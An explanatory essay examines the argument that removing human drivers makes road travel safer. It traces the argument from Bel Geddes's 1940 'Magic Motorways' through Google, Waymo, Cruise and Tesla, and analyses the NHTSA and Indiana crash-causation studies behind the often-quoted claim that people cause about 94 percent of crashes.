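# Taking the human out of the loop: the safety argument for driverless vehicles and its critics

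## What does it mean to take the human out of the loop?

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, accelerates and brakes, and nobody on board has to drive or be ready to take over. In June 2026 a United Nations standards forum adopted the first global rules for such systems, a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving failed to come true. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

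Designers usually justify driverless vehicles on safety grounds. Sparrow and Howard (2017) remarked in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that every engineer's presentation they had seen on the subject began with a statistic about road deaths. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project at the time, called the driver "that least reliable part of the car" in his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*. This idea underlies the removal argument, which holds that taking fallible people out of the control of vehicles makes travel safer. The argument also extends to aviation, where computers have taken over many elements of flying but airliners still carry pilots. Its critics mostly accept that people make mistakes at the controls but dispute the conclusion drawn from this.

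The loop is a control loop, the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting by which a person or computer controls a vehicle. When a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 miles an hour and a man is standing at the kerb, the driver has to notice him, judge whether he is about to step out, and press the brake. The man sees the car slow and starts to walk, so the driver has a new scene to take in. The cycle repeats many times before the car stops. A computer goes through the same stages, using cameras, radar and laser sensors to detect the man and an electrical signal to apply the brake. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) uses this parallel, under the labels sense, plan and act, to describe how a person and a machine can work on the same driving task. Either can fail at any stage. A driver who misses the man while looking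 at a phone has failed at sensing, and one who sees him but wrongly expects him to wait has failed at planning.

Driving consists of several such loops, nested inside one another. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) distinguish three in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*. In the innermost, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the driver adjusts steering and speed. In the middle one, over seconds to minutes, the driver responds to objects and events, changes lanes and gets through intersections. In the outermost, over minutes to hours, the driver picks a destination and a route. At the crossing, pressing the brake harder is part of the innermost loop, giving way is part of the middle one, and choosing this road is part of the outermost.

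Engineers call the two inner loops together the dynamic driving task. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the field's international vocabulary, excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destination from this task. A passenger who types an address into a car with no steering wheel therefore still has a part in the outermost loop, and taking the human out of the loop means removing them only from the inner two.

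The phrase came to driving from aviation. Merat and colleagues trace one of its earliest uses to a 1972 patent by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, for a system in which "the controller could be left out of the loop" while a computer directed the planes.

### Four places for a person

In the most familiar arrangement at the crossing, a person controls the car, with hands on the wheel and eyes on the man at the kerb. Merat and colleagues describe this driver as "in the loop", which requires both physical control and attention to the situation. A person who supervises has given up physical control but keeps watching, ready to brake if the car does not. They call this being "on the loop".

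A person can also help from far away. Suppose a crossing guard is waving traffic through and the software cannot interpret the gesture. The car stops and sends a request to a control centre, where someone looks at the camera picture and replies that the wave means go, and the software drives on. This is called remote assistance, because a distant person supplies information or advice while the vehicle's own system still does the driving. Shi and colleagues separate it from remote driving, in which the distant person steers and brakes in real time. Finally, there may be nobody to help, in which case the software has to cope with the crossing guard by itself or bring the car to a safe stop. A driverless car may or may not have remote assistance, since "driverless" means only that nobody on board has to drive.

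"Out of the loop" also has a second, easily confused meaning. Merat and colleagues use it to describe what a person is actually doing, so a driver who holds the wheel but pays no attention to the road is already out of the loop. They treat in, on and out as points on a continuum. The ISO/SAE vocabulary instead defines a person's role by what the designer intended, so someone who neglects the road with cruise control switched on "still has the role of driver". A person assigned to supervise can therefore drift out of the loop without anyone having planned it. The removal argument is that people should be taken out of the loop on purpose, partly because they will drift out anyway.

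### Levels of automation and operating domains

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's edition of the same standard, sorts driving automation into six levels. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, defines Levels 1 to 5 in plain language in its crash-reporting order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

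| Level | Name | What the system does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No sustained part of the driving | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or brakes and accelerates, but not both at once | Do the rest and stay fully engaged |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers, brakes and accelerates in some circumstances | Stay fully engaged |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | All the driving in some circumstances | Be ready to take over on request |
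| 4 | High driving automation | All the driving in some circumstances | Nothing, within those circumstances |
| 5 | Full driving automation | All the driving in all circumstances | Nothing |

NHTSA calls Levels 1 and 2 advanced driver assistance. The automation steers or brakes, but a person must watch and remains responsible. At Level 3 the system does all the driving while it is on, but someone in the driver's seat must be able to accept a handover, the transfer of control from automation to a person, often at short notice, so driverless operation begins at Level 4.

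The levels describe a feature while it is switched on, not the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a freeway and at Level 0 five minutes later. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it steps in only for a moment, and a driver whose car brakes this way is still driving without automation on this scale.

Level 4 and Level 5 differ in their operating domain (in the standards, the "operational design domain"), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. Domains tend to start small. Google set a cap of 25 miles an hour for the prototypes that Urmson (2015) announced for the streets of Mountain View in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes*. The regulator, NHTSA, describes the same pattern in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), saying that a small, slow, local deployment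 can grow over time to include entirely different capabilities.

Any claim about a driverless vehicle's safety holds only for a particular domain, the conditions in which the vehicle operates. A fair human benchmark is the crash rate of people on comparable roads, because national figures include driving in conditions, such as snow, that the vehicle may avoid. Rare cases still arise within a narrow domain, and Sparrow and Howard write that with enough driverless vehicles on the roads, "even the rarest of circumstances becomes inevitable". Each of these cases is uncommon, but there are so many that some will always be new to the system.

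### The removal argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human error causes most crashes.
2. A machine would not make those errors.
3. It would add few errors of its own.
4. Taking the person away costs little of value.
5. Keeping a person as backup is not a safer alternative.

Therefore, removing the person makes travel safer.

Much of this argument appears in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* (Urmson, 2016), a statement to a US Senate committee. Urmson supported the first premise with a figure of 94 percent, which critics dispute, and the second by saying that Google's car "doesn't get tired, distracted, or angry". The third appears in Google's dealings with its regulator. According to NHTSA's (2016) summary, Google held that the software would consistently make the optimal decisions for the safety of occupants and other road users, and that a passenger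 with access to the controls might try to override it.

That worry also contains the fourth premise, which supporters seldom state. If a person's intervention is mainly a hazard, little is lost by removing the person. Urmson told the podcast 99% Invisible that leaving people out lets a designer "remove a part of the system that you can't design".

Others have argued for the fifth premise more bluntly. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), written when the company was still a Google project, ends with the suspicion that keeping bored or tired people attentive is "probably just as hard" as getting a car to drive itself. Hod Lipson, a professor of mechanical engineering, and the writer Melba Kurman argue in Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You* that "humans and robots should not take turns at the wheel". They grant that people and machines work well together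 in surgery. Driving is different, they say, because it is tedious, so people gladly give it up, and because when duties shift between two parties, each is prone to assume that the other is handling the task.

A little algebra shows how the premises depend on one another. Suppose that human drivers in some operating domain have *H* crashes over a fixed distance, that a share *e* of these comes from human error, and that a machine would avoid a share *p* of the error crashes. The machine brings *n* new crashes of its own. A further *r* happen because no person was there to avert them. The driverless total *D* is then

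*D* = *H*(1 − *ep*) + *n* + *r*

This leaves aside crashes without human error that a machine might also avoid. Premise 1 is that *e* is large, premise 2 that *p* is close to one, premise 3 that *n* is small and premise 4 that *r* is small. Premise 5 is that *B*, the total for the same machine with a human backup, is no lower than *D*.

As an invented example, let *H* be 100 and *e* be 90 percent. A machine that avoids two thirds of the error crashes, adds 15 of its own and fails to avert 10 ends up with 65 crashes. If it avoids only one third, adds 25 and fails to avert 15, it ends up with 110. Human error accounts for 90 of the original crashes in both cases, yet in the second, removing the driver has made travel more dangerous. Even in the first, a supervised version of the machine that ended up with 55 would be the better choice. The premises can compensate for one another to some extent,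 as when a machine that makes many errors of its own also prevents many human ones, but the conclusion fails if any premise is wrong by enough.

A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag, causing the car behind to run into it, adds to *n*, whereas a car that correctly follows its rules into a situation that a person would have sensed was going wrong adds to *r*. The second car lacks adaptability, the ability to act sensibly in situations that neither training nor rules provided for. Crash records contain *H* and, with a good deal of interpretation, *e*. They contain almost nothing about how often people avert crashes, because averted crashes are rarely reported.

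Once driverless cars have covered enough miles, researchers can count *D* directly and compare it with the human benchmark, without estimating *e*, *p*, *n* or *r*. A low count would make up for doubts about any of the first four premises, at least within the domain where the cars ran. It would not settle the fifth premise, because *B* belongs to a different kind of car.

So a reader can accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion, as several specialists have. At the hearing where Urmson testified, the safety engineer Mary Cummings told the Senate Commerce Committee that human limitations and distraction "are real threats on the road", but she called self-driving systems "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment". Others have challenged the third premise. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* quotes Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon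 University, who told Congress in 2023 that "computers make mistakes too". It also quotes the law professor Matthew Wansley, who expects autonomous vehicles to make errors that human drivers would not.

Michael Nees argued in The Conversation in 2015 that even a low failure rate would produce many failures across hundreds of millions of vehicles. His example was a prototype that had just crossed the United States and driven 99 percent of the way without problems. The engineers on board took over for ordinary things such as a police car on the shoulder. Nadine Sarter, interviewed for the same 99% Invisible programme as Urmson, rejected the fifth premise and wanted a driver in the vehicle who could at least intervene when necessary.

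Sparrow and Howard expect the engineers to be proved right eventually, but they argue that selling driverless vehicles is unethical until the vehicles are safer than human drivers. Once the vehicles pose less risk to third parties, they argue, driving by hand should be illegal. To meet their standard, the vehicles must cause fewer deaths than human drivers would at the same speeds, but they can still sometimes crash.

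### Reasons that do not depend on safety

Safety has never been the only argument for driverless vehicles. In his 2015 announcement, Urmson also said that people would get back time they lose to traffic and that those who cannot drive would be able to reach more places. In a profile for the Rockefeller Foundation, he estimated that Americans spend 52 minutes a day commuting, about 4 percent of their lives, though he called safety the bigger goal. In his Senate testimony, he added that driverless vehicles would lower the cost of public transport and free land now used for parking. He closed by quoting Justin Harford, a legally blind man who had told California regulators that the real issue was "who gets to access transportation and commerce and who doesn't".

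Companies also have a financial motive to develop driverless vehicles. Nautilus quotes a calculation by Larry Burns, a former General Motors executive, that a company would make $30 billion a year if it captured a tenth of the 3 trillion miles Americans drive annually and made a profit of 10 cents a mile.

All of these reasons would hold even if a driverless car were only as safe as a human-driven one, so none of them is evidence that it is safer. Like the fifth premise, they favor removing the human backup, and they do so more strongly. A blind passenger cannot serve as the backup driver. A commuter who has to watch the road cannot sleep, and Sparrow and Howard doubt that customers would see the point of a driverless car that still required their attention. A company could conclude that a human backup would prevent some crashes and still have strong reasons to leave out the steering wheel.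 In 2015, Waymo gave both safety and wider access to transport as motives. Most of its explanation concerns test drivers who stopped paying attention, and a sentence in parentheses adds that the company was also persuaded by "the opportunity to help everyone get around".

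## How did the argument lead to driverless car programmes?

People made the safety argument for removing the driver decades before any computer could drive a car. In the summer of 1939, five million visitors to the New York World's Fair saw Futurama, a General Motors exhibit by the designer Norman Bel Geddes. They rode around a large model of America and its motorways as they might look in 1960. The sixteen-minute ride left no time to explain how the roads worked, so Bel Geddes explained them in a book, *Magic Motorways* (1940), whose third chapter is titled "Eliminate the Human Factor in Driving".

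The chapter begins with thirty years of improvements to the car. Manufacturers had added the self-starter, four-wheel brakes, electric headlights and shatterproof glass, and cars had become three times as fast, but the driver had not improved. He saw no better than in 1910, reacted no faster and, in the chapter's words, "gets drunk just as easily". Some of his limits were physical, and even a careful driver could not overcome them. The average person takes three quarters of a second to reach the brake after seeing a danger. In that time a car travels 55 feet at 50 miles an hour, and 22 feet at 20 miles an hour, which is the same distance it then needs to stop at that lower speed.

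Bel Geddes had little faith in the usual remedies. A motorist driving the 350 miles from Jacksonville to Miami passed 6,760 signs, about 19 a mile, and he thought people heckled like this felt little guilt about evading the rules. He thought stricter driving tests would not help either, because even if only the best tenth of drivers could get a licence, each of them would at some time drive worse than on the day of the test. He also stated, without giving a source, that human failure caused "nine out of ten accidents", close to the 94 percent that driverless car companies quoted in the 2010s. He concluded that drivers would make mistakes wherever they had the opportunity, and that a device was better than a law because it worked on everyone, including people who would ignore the law.

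Railways already had such devices. Engineers had divided the track into blocks and wired the rails so that a train in one block set a warning signal for the train behind. If the second train kept coming, the system could stop it automatically. Another device halted the train if the driver's hand fell from the controls. Bel Geddes wanted something similar for cars, and he pointed out that the railway systems depended on equipment in both the train and the track.

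His remedy was therefore to rebuild the road as well as the car. He predicted that by 1960 equipment in both would keep a car in its lane until it could safely leave, match its speed to that of the road it was about to join, and let it travel at full speed through dense fog. Every car would have to carry the equipment. "They still blunder, of course, but when they do, they are harmless," he wrote of the motorists of 1960. Despite the chapter's title, he wanted to keep drivers and correct their mistakes. They could take their hands off the wheel but would still decide how fast to go.

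The book's best evidence is the safety record of the Holland Tunnel under the Hudson River, which had one fatal accident for every 47 million vehicle miles. The tunnel separated traffic in the two directions, kept pedestrians off the roadway and held all cars to a uniform speed. Bel Geddes calculated that the same conditions nationwide would cut annual road deaths from 32,000 to fewer than 6,000. That was optimistic, since a city street cannot work like a tunnel. But the people driving in the tunnel were the same fallible people who drove everywhere else. Better roads can prevent many of the crashes blamed on human error, so the first premise of the removal argument does not by itself show that the driver is what needs to change.

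Reviewers paid less attention to this. They wrote mainly about a highway on which cars would in effect drive themselves across the country in 24 hours, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Job 384, Magic Motorways Book, 1938-1956*, an archive record. The idea was not Bel Geddes's alone. In *Safety Workers Recruit Science In Battle on Highway Fatalities*, a newspaper feature of the period, Joseph LaBine promised gadgets that would "Eliminate Human Element in Autos of the Future".

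### From the desert to Google

The programmes that finally produced driverless cars did not alter the road. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted vehicles that could travel without soldiers aboard, and in the 2000s it offered prizes for cars that could drive themselves. The first races crossed a desert, where no cable or signal could guide a car, so each car had to carry all its guidance equipment. Sebastian Thrun, then a robotics professor at Stanford, recalled in his talk *Google's driverless car* that a hundred teams turned up and their cars "went nowhere". His team then built the first car to complete the course. Urmson was technology director of the team that won DARPA's 2007 race through a mock city.

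Both men went to Google, whose self-driving car project began in 2009. X, the research arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, describes the project in *Waymo* as a radical experiment "to improve road safety by removing the driver entirely". But the first target, according to Waymo's *Our mission is to be the world’s most trusted driver*, was to drive ten uninterrupted routes of 100 miles each, which tested whether a car could drive itself rather than whether it was safer. When Google announced the project in October 2010, Associated Press' *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010) quoted Thrun's assurance that a backup driver always sat behind the wheel. According to X, the decision to build a fully self-driving car came later, after employees who had borrowed the cars for commuting could not stay attentive. Some of the founders may have wanted to remove the driver from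 the start, but X's phrase describes the project's later aim better than the aims it first announced.

Thrun's own reason was personal. As Nathan Olivarez-Giles reported in *Google’s Driverless Car project is personal for engineer Sebastian Thrun* (2011), Thrun told the TED conference that at 18 he had lost his best friend, Harold, in a car accident, and that he had decided to dedicate his life to saving a million people a year. He added that almost all deaths of young people in driving accidents come from human error, not machine error, and "can therefore be prevented by machines".

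The "therefore" depends on two unstated premises, that a machine would avoid the errors people make and that it would add few of its own. Google made a more modest claim in its announcement, which Seth Weintraub quoted in *Would you let Google drive you to work?* (2010). It said that more than 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year and that it hoped to cut that number "perhaps by as much as half". If human error lies behind nine tenths of those deaths, halving the total would still allow for many errors that the machine fails to avoid or introduces itself.

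### Urmson's case against driver assistance

Urmson's 2015 TED talk became the project's standard explanation. In *Scenes from the street, June 2015*, on its blog, the company referred readers to the talk for its reasons for building a fully self-driving vehicle. Urmson opened with Karl Benz, who invented the automobile in 1885 and crashed it into a wall on its first public outing. He said people had spent the 130 years since then working around the driver with stronger cars, seat belts and air bags, and had more recently begun making the car smarter "to fix that bug, the driver".

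Most of the argument was about driver assistance. Urmson rejected the conventional view that carmakers could improve such systems step by step until the cars drove themselves, comparing it to jumping very hard in the hope of one day flying. One of his reasons was that people pay less attention as the technology gets better, as the commuting employees had shown.

Urmson also used arithmetic to argue that driver-assistance systems would not grow into self-driving ones. Human drivers in America make a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles, so an assistance system has to step in correctly about that often. A self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 a mile, which comes to 100 million decisions for each time the assistance system has to act. This gap also shows how demanding the third premise is, because a self-driving system has far more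 chances to make an error than an assistance system does, although most errors would do no harm, since the next decision comes a tenth of a second later.

His remaining reason was that a self-driving car can respond better to uncertainty. If a pedestrian might step into the road, an assistance system cannot brake, because drivers would not accept a car that kept braking unexpectedly. A self-driving car can slow down, collect more sensor data and then react. This is a real advantage, but it depends partly on what customers will tolerate. A car with a person at the wheel could also slow down in uncertain cases if its owner allowed it.

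Urmson accepted that driver assistance could save lives. As an illustration, he supposed that automatic braking might avoid half of the accidents that drivers fail to prevent, which would save 17,000 American lives a year. Google had used the same fraction in 2010 to describe what it believed self-driving cars could achieve. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, later applied it to Autopilot, his company's driver assistance system. He said that if every car had Autopilot, about half a million of the world's million or more annual road deaths would not have happened. Musk presented this as arithmetic, and Popular Science's *Driverless car proponents love this stat. Too bad it’s a wreck*, an excerpt from a 2019 history of the American car by Dan Albert, quotes him telling a journalist to "do the bloody math". Of the three, only Google used the figure to argue for removing the driver.

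The case for full self-driving rested on benefits that driver assistance could not provide. When the TED host, Chris Anderson, asked about Tesla's approach, Urmson replied that driver assistance could save many lives in the interim. But he called full self-driving "the only way to go" to take safety to "the end case", help blind people get around and free land used for parking.

He also appealed to urgency, telling the audience that 34 people had died on America's roads while he spoke. His own figure of 33,000 American deaths a year implies about one death during a talk of about a quarter of an hour, and 34 is roughly the worldwide number for that time.

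The design of the cars followed from the argument. In Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), Urmson explained that designing a prototype from scratch had let the team remove the steering wheel and pedals, move the sensors to where they could see best, and add backup systems for braking, steering and computing, so that the backup was machinery rather than a human driver. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has also built vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Even so, when Google's prototypes first went onto public roads, Urmson put safety drivers in them, with a removable wheel and pedals.

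Urmson ended his talk by saying that his elder son, then 11, could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that the team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". That set a deadline of about the end of 2019. The project, by then called Waymo, opened its driverless service to the general public in 2020, but only in the Phoenix area.

### "Humans are terrible drivers"

General Motors, the company behind Futurama, had meanwhile bought a driverless car start-up, Cruise, for about $1 billion. Cruise relied on the comparison with human failings early on. In April 2023, Eamon Barrett's *But Americans still don't trust driverless cars* quoted the company's assurance that "our cars do not get distracted, they don't drive drunk". Three months later, Cruise made the argument more harshly. Axios' *Robotaxis face their moment of truth* (2023) reports that it took out full-page advertisements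 in The New York Times and several California newspapers saying that "humans are terrible drivers" and that 42,795 people had died in car crashes the year before.

The week the advertisements ran, the California Public Utilities Commission had put off deciding whether Cruise and Waymo could charge for rides at all hours across San Francisco. The city's fire chief had complained of driverless cars running over hoses and blocking fire engines. A Cruise spokesperson said the advertisements were part of a push ahead of the vote, according to Matt Posky's *Cruise Ad Insults Human Drivers, Gets Criticized*. Waymo made the same case in gentler language, telling Axios that "every single day of delay" in deploying its lifesaving technology affected road safety. KSFO's *Despite All the Problems, Cruise and Waymo Say You’re the Terrible Driver* noted that Waymo had also published a study of how often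 people break the speed limit.

Cruise's advertisement set 42,795 road deaths beside a figure for collisions. Iulian Dnistran's *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism* (2023) reports its main claim, that the cars had 92 percent fewer collisions "as the primary contributor", which counts only crashes for which the Cruise car was mainly responsible. According to the company, its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions overall than human drivers in comparable surroundings, and 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. These figures came from Cruise's first million driverless miles. *Self Driving Car Fan Fiction*, a rebuttal from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, puts the American death rate in 2020 at 1.34 for every 100 million miles, including drunk and reckless driving. At that rate, human drivers would cause about one hundredth of a death in a million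 miles, so Cruise's cars had not driven nearly far enough to show whether they would reduce deaths.

Critics also attacked the reasoning. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, called it "unscrupulous" to use those deaths to promote "an unproven and unsafe product". *AV Safety and the False Dilemma Fallacy* (2023), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, objected that the companies offered a choice between human drivers who kill people and immature robotaxis that stay sober but make other mistakes. It proposed that the companies instead choose their safety measures in advance and use them to show that the cars were no worse than human drivers during development. The objection is sound, since the failings of human drivers were not evidence that Cruise's cars were better.

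In October the state's motor vehicle department revoked Cruise's licences because, officials said, the company had left out key facts about an accident on October 2. Cruise then grounded all its robotaxis, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, as Fortune (2023) reported.

### How companies word the argument now

Waymo has since changed its emphasis and now argues for replacing the human driver with a better one. *Safety*, the page that sets out its case, still calls the present state of road safety "unacceptable" and Waymo's system "always alert". But where X cited the 94 percent figure, Waymo now leads with its crash record. It reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than an average human driver over the same distance in the cities where it operates. Waymo also calls its technology "the Waymo Driver" and says its mission is to be the world's most trusted driver.

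On the same page, Waymo names four things that together can prevent most serious injuries: constant attention, keeping to the speed limit, compulsory seat belts and new cars. Only the first really calls for a machine, since a taxi company with human drivers could buy new cars, limit their speed and refuse to move until everyone had buckled up. Some of the benefit Waymo describes may therefore come from how it runs its fleet.

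Tesla has kept the older form of the argument. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, its vice president of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, repeated the 94 percent figure, according to the Tesla news site Teslarati. Badar Shaikh's *Tesla Engineering VP Lars Moravy Urges Ted Cruz-Led Senate Commerce Committee* (2026) reports Moravy's claim that Tesla's robotaxis remove human distraction and will help to "dramatically cut accident rates". Moravy cited a figure of 5.1 million miles between major collisions for Teslas using the company's Full Self-Driving feature, against roughly 699,000 for the average human driver. But Tesla has required customers to supervise that feature at all times. To the extent that they do, the figure measures the person and the machine together, and is little evidence of how safely the machine would drive alone.

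Companies also appeal to national advantage. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the same hearing in his *Written Testimony* (2026) that federal leadership would make American transportation safer, more accessible and "more competitive". Jeff Farrah, head of the industry's trade association, asked in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026) for a federal framework based on the document *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles*.

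Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the hearing, said that driverless cars do not exist, because "the companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers", according to ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*. On this view, a company that takes the human driver out of the car takes on that person's responsibilities, including for any errors.

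### Safety and money

The founders' concern for safety looks sincere. Thrun's reason for caring about road deaths was decades old, and Google began without an obvious way to make money from the cars. The Los Angeles Times' *Google is testing self-driving cars* (2010) called it unclear how the company planned to profit. Weintraub suggested advertising, with cars that drove people past a sponsor's restaurant, and pointed out that passengers could browse the web. He thought the project was more likely a way to keep engineers inspired. In 2015 Urmson was still undecided about how to bring the cars to market and said only that sharing might work better than private ownership. Google could still have had a commercial motive, since a company with $30 billion in cash can afford to develop a technology before it knows how to sell it.

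Money had more influence on which safety measures companies pursued. Albert, the historian of the car, points to cheaper ones that already exist. Cities can rebuild streets to slow vehicles to less dangerous speeds, and ordinary cars can brake for obstacles even when the driver is not paying attention. Slower streets give technology companies little to sell, and Albert thinks they also lack the "gee-whiz appeal" of the driverless car, which people expect to "unleash trillions of dollars of economic activity".

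A similar interest may have shaped Futurama, the exhibit Bel Geddes designed for a carmaker. He wrote in the book that cars were "in no way responsible for our traffic problem" and put all the blame on the roads, a conclusion that suited the carmaker. His remedy depended on public spending on roads, whereas Google's approach needed no new roads, so a company could pursue it alone and charge for the result.

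Cruise's safety and commercial motives are hard to separate. Forbes reported that driverless cars were Vogt's "true calling" and that road deaths were part of what motivated him, and nothing in the record shows that he was insincere. Yet his company made its bluntest attack on human drivers when it needed permission to charge fares to more passengers.

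## Do people cause nine out of ten crashes?

Unlike Bel Geddes's figure of nine accidents in ten, the 94 percent that Google quoted 75 years later has a known source, a US government survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007. Congress asked for the survey because engineers designing systems to prevent crashes needed to understand the moments before a collision, and existing databases had little information about those moments.

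For the *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), NHTSA's report to Congress, researchers listened to police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before it was cleared. At the scene they interviewed drivers and witnesses and inspected the vehicles and the road. They included only crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, brought out an ambulance and left at least one car or other light vehicle needing a tow. The final sample had about 5,470 crashes. NHTSA weighted each one according to its chance of being selected, so that together they represented about 2.19 million crashes nationwide.

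The researchers treated a crash as a chain of events. They identified the critical event, the one that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car crossing into the next lane. Then they looked for the critical reason, meaning the immediate reason for that event, such as the driver falling asleep. They normally chose one critical reason per crash. They listed rain, worn tyres, a conversation with a passenger and anything else that might have mattered as associated factors, without judging whether they had contributed.

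NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), the fact sheet that made the number famous, assigns the critical reason to a driver in 94 percent of the crashes, give or take 2.2 points. Vehicles and the environment each account for about 2 percent, and in another 2 percent the reason was unknown. The report to Congress divides the drivers' errors as follows.

| Type of error | Share of crashes assigned to drivers | Most common forms |
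|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Failing to look, or looking without seeing (20%); distraction inside the vehicle (11%) |
| Decision | 34% | Driving too fast for conditions (8%); taking a curve too fast (5%) |
| Performance | 10% | Overcorrecting (5%); poor control of direction (5%) |
| Non-performance | 7% | Falling asleep (3%); heart attack or other physical impairment (2%) |
| Other or unknown | 8% | |

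NHTSA warned in the fact sheet that the critical reason in these figures is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault. In the 2008 report, it also conceded that choosing a single reason can be subjective.

One case in that report shows what choosing a critical reason involved. A woman in a pickup truck tried to pass a minivan in heavy rain, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. Her rear tyres had a thirty-second of an inch of tread left, and she had felt the back of the truck slip. The researcher listed the tyres and the rain as associated factors and gave "too fast for conditions" as the critical reason, so the crash counts towards the 94 percent attributed to drivers. That is defensible, since she could have driven more slowly, but better tyres might also have kept the truck on course, and replacing her with a computer would not have changed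 the tyres.

In the other case, a woman drove through a stop sign that was completely hidden by leaves and branches, and hit a car crossing her path. She insisted that she had looked for a sign. This time the researcher assigned the critical reason to the road. Road design was the critical reason in only three of the sampled crashes, although about 16 percent of the vehicles had at least one road-related factor listed, usually a wet or slick surface. The survey may also have missed faults in vehicles, because the researchers inspected them only from the outside. They could see a bald tyre but probably not a worn part inside the steering.

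### The Indiana study

NHTSA's survey followed an earlier study, *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1979), which reported on several years of work by Indiana University for the same agency. "Tri-level" refers to three levels of detail. According to an interim report, the university collected police reports for Monroe County, Indiana, sent technicians to accidents as they happened, and had a team of specialists from several disciplines independently examine a sample of them. The specialists examined 420 accidents in all.

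Unlike NHTSA's researchers, the Indiana investigators named causes. They found human causes in 93 percent of the specialists' cases, environmental causes in 34 percent and vehicle causes in 13 percent. These figures add up to 140 percent because the investigators could name several causes for one accident. David Shinar, an Israeli road safety researcher who had worked on the study, gives that total in his lecture slides, *Crash Causation, Countermeasures, and Policy Implications* (2019). In a British study from 1975, the total was 130 percent, with human causes in 94 percent of crashes.

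### One crash with seven causes

An invented crash shows how causes can add up to more than 100 percent. On a foggy morning a man drives along a wide, straight road at 45 miles an hour. The limit drops to 30, but a branch half hides the sign and he does not notice it. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing with no signal. The driver first sees him from 150 feet away, takes a second and a half to react and brakes hard. The car needs about 195 feet to stop, so it is still going about 30 miles an hour when it hits the pedestrian.

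If this driver obeys the signs and signals he can see, each of the following was necessary for the crash, because removing any one alone would have prevented it.

| Factor | What happens without it | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's speed | From 30 miles an hour he stops about 40 feet short | The driver |
| The pedestrian's decision to step out | The car passes before he crosses | The pedestrian |
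| Fog | The driver sees him early enough to stop | Nobody |
| The branch over the sign | The driver reads the limit and slows to 30 | Whoever maintains the road |
| The lack of a signal | A red light stops the car | Traffic planners |
| The wide, straight road | A speed hump or narrower lanes slow the car to 30 | The road's designers |
| The lack of automatic braking | The car reacts in half a second and stops in about 130 feet | The car's manufacturer |

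A researcher using NHTSA's method would have to choose one of these, and would probably choose the driver's speed, because he could see the fog and was the last person with much chance of preventing the crash. An investigator who listed every cause would count the crash under people, the environment and vehicles. Each category's share is the proportion of crashes in which that kind of factor was a cause, so the shares need not add up to 100 percent. For this crash alone, they add up to 300 percent.

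By the same reasoning, if 93 of every 100 accidents in the Indiana figures had a human cause and 34 had an environmental one, at least 27 had both. So someone had also made a mistake in roughly four fifths or more of the accidents where the road or the weather was a cause. The share of accidents with only a human cause must lie between 46 percent, if environmental and vehicle causes never coincided, and 66 percent, if every accident with a vehicle cause also had an environmental one. Human error alone therefore accounts for around half to two thirds of the accidents, a large share but well short of nine tenths.

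### Why the last person gets the blame

Both methods tend to single out the driver, for different reasons. NHTSA's does so by definition, since the critical reason is usually the failure closest in time to the crash, and the last person able to act is usually driving. In the fog crash, the pedestrian would have been safe if either the driver or the planner who left out a signal ten years earlier had chosen differently, but only the driver's choice could be the critical reason because the planner's came too early.

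The Indiana investigators looked further back, but they still had to decide what counted as a failure. In *Crash causes, countermeasures, and safety policy implications* (2019), Shinar attributes the belief that people cause about 90 percent of crashes to what he calls threshold bias. Investigators compare each part of the system with a standard of what is normal, and they set it higher for some parts than for others. In an example from his lecture, a 50-year-old driving a 2002 Toyota Yaris at 90 kilometres an hour on an old two-lane country road runs off it in a bend. The driver failed if a normal driver is always alert and always picks the right speed. The road is acceptable if it only has to match other old country roads, and so is the car if it only has to pass inspection. But if the standard is the safest modern road design and a car that corrects skids by itself, the road and the car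 failed too.

The answer also depends on who investigates. Shinar's slides cite a study of 148 crashes in Oxfordshire from 1937, in which the police found a human cause in 99 percent of cases and engineers found road defects in 76 percent. He notes how steady the human share has been across countries and decades, and asks whether this reflects the crashes themselves or the way investigators think. It could be either, since the figure would also be steady if people really did cause nine in ten crashes. Studies that share the same standards cannot separate the two explanations.

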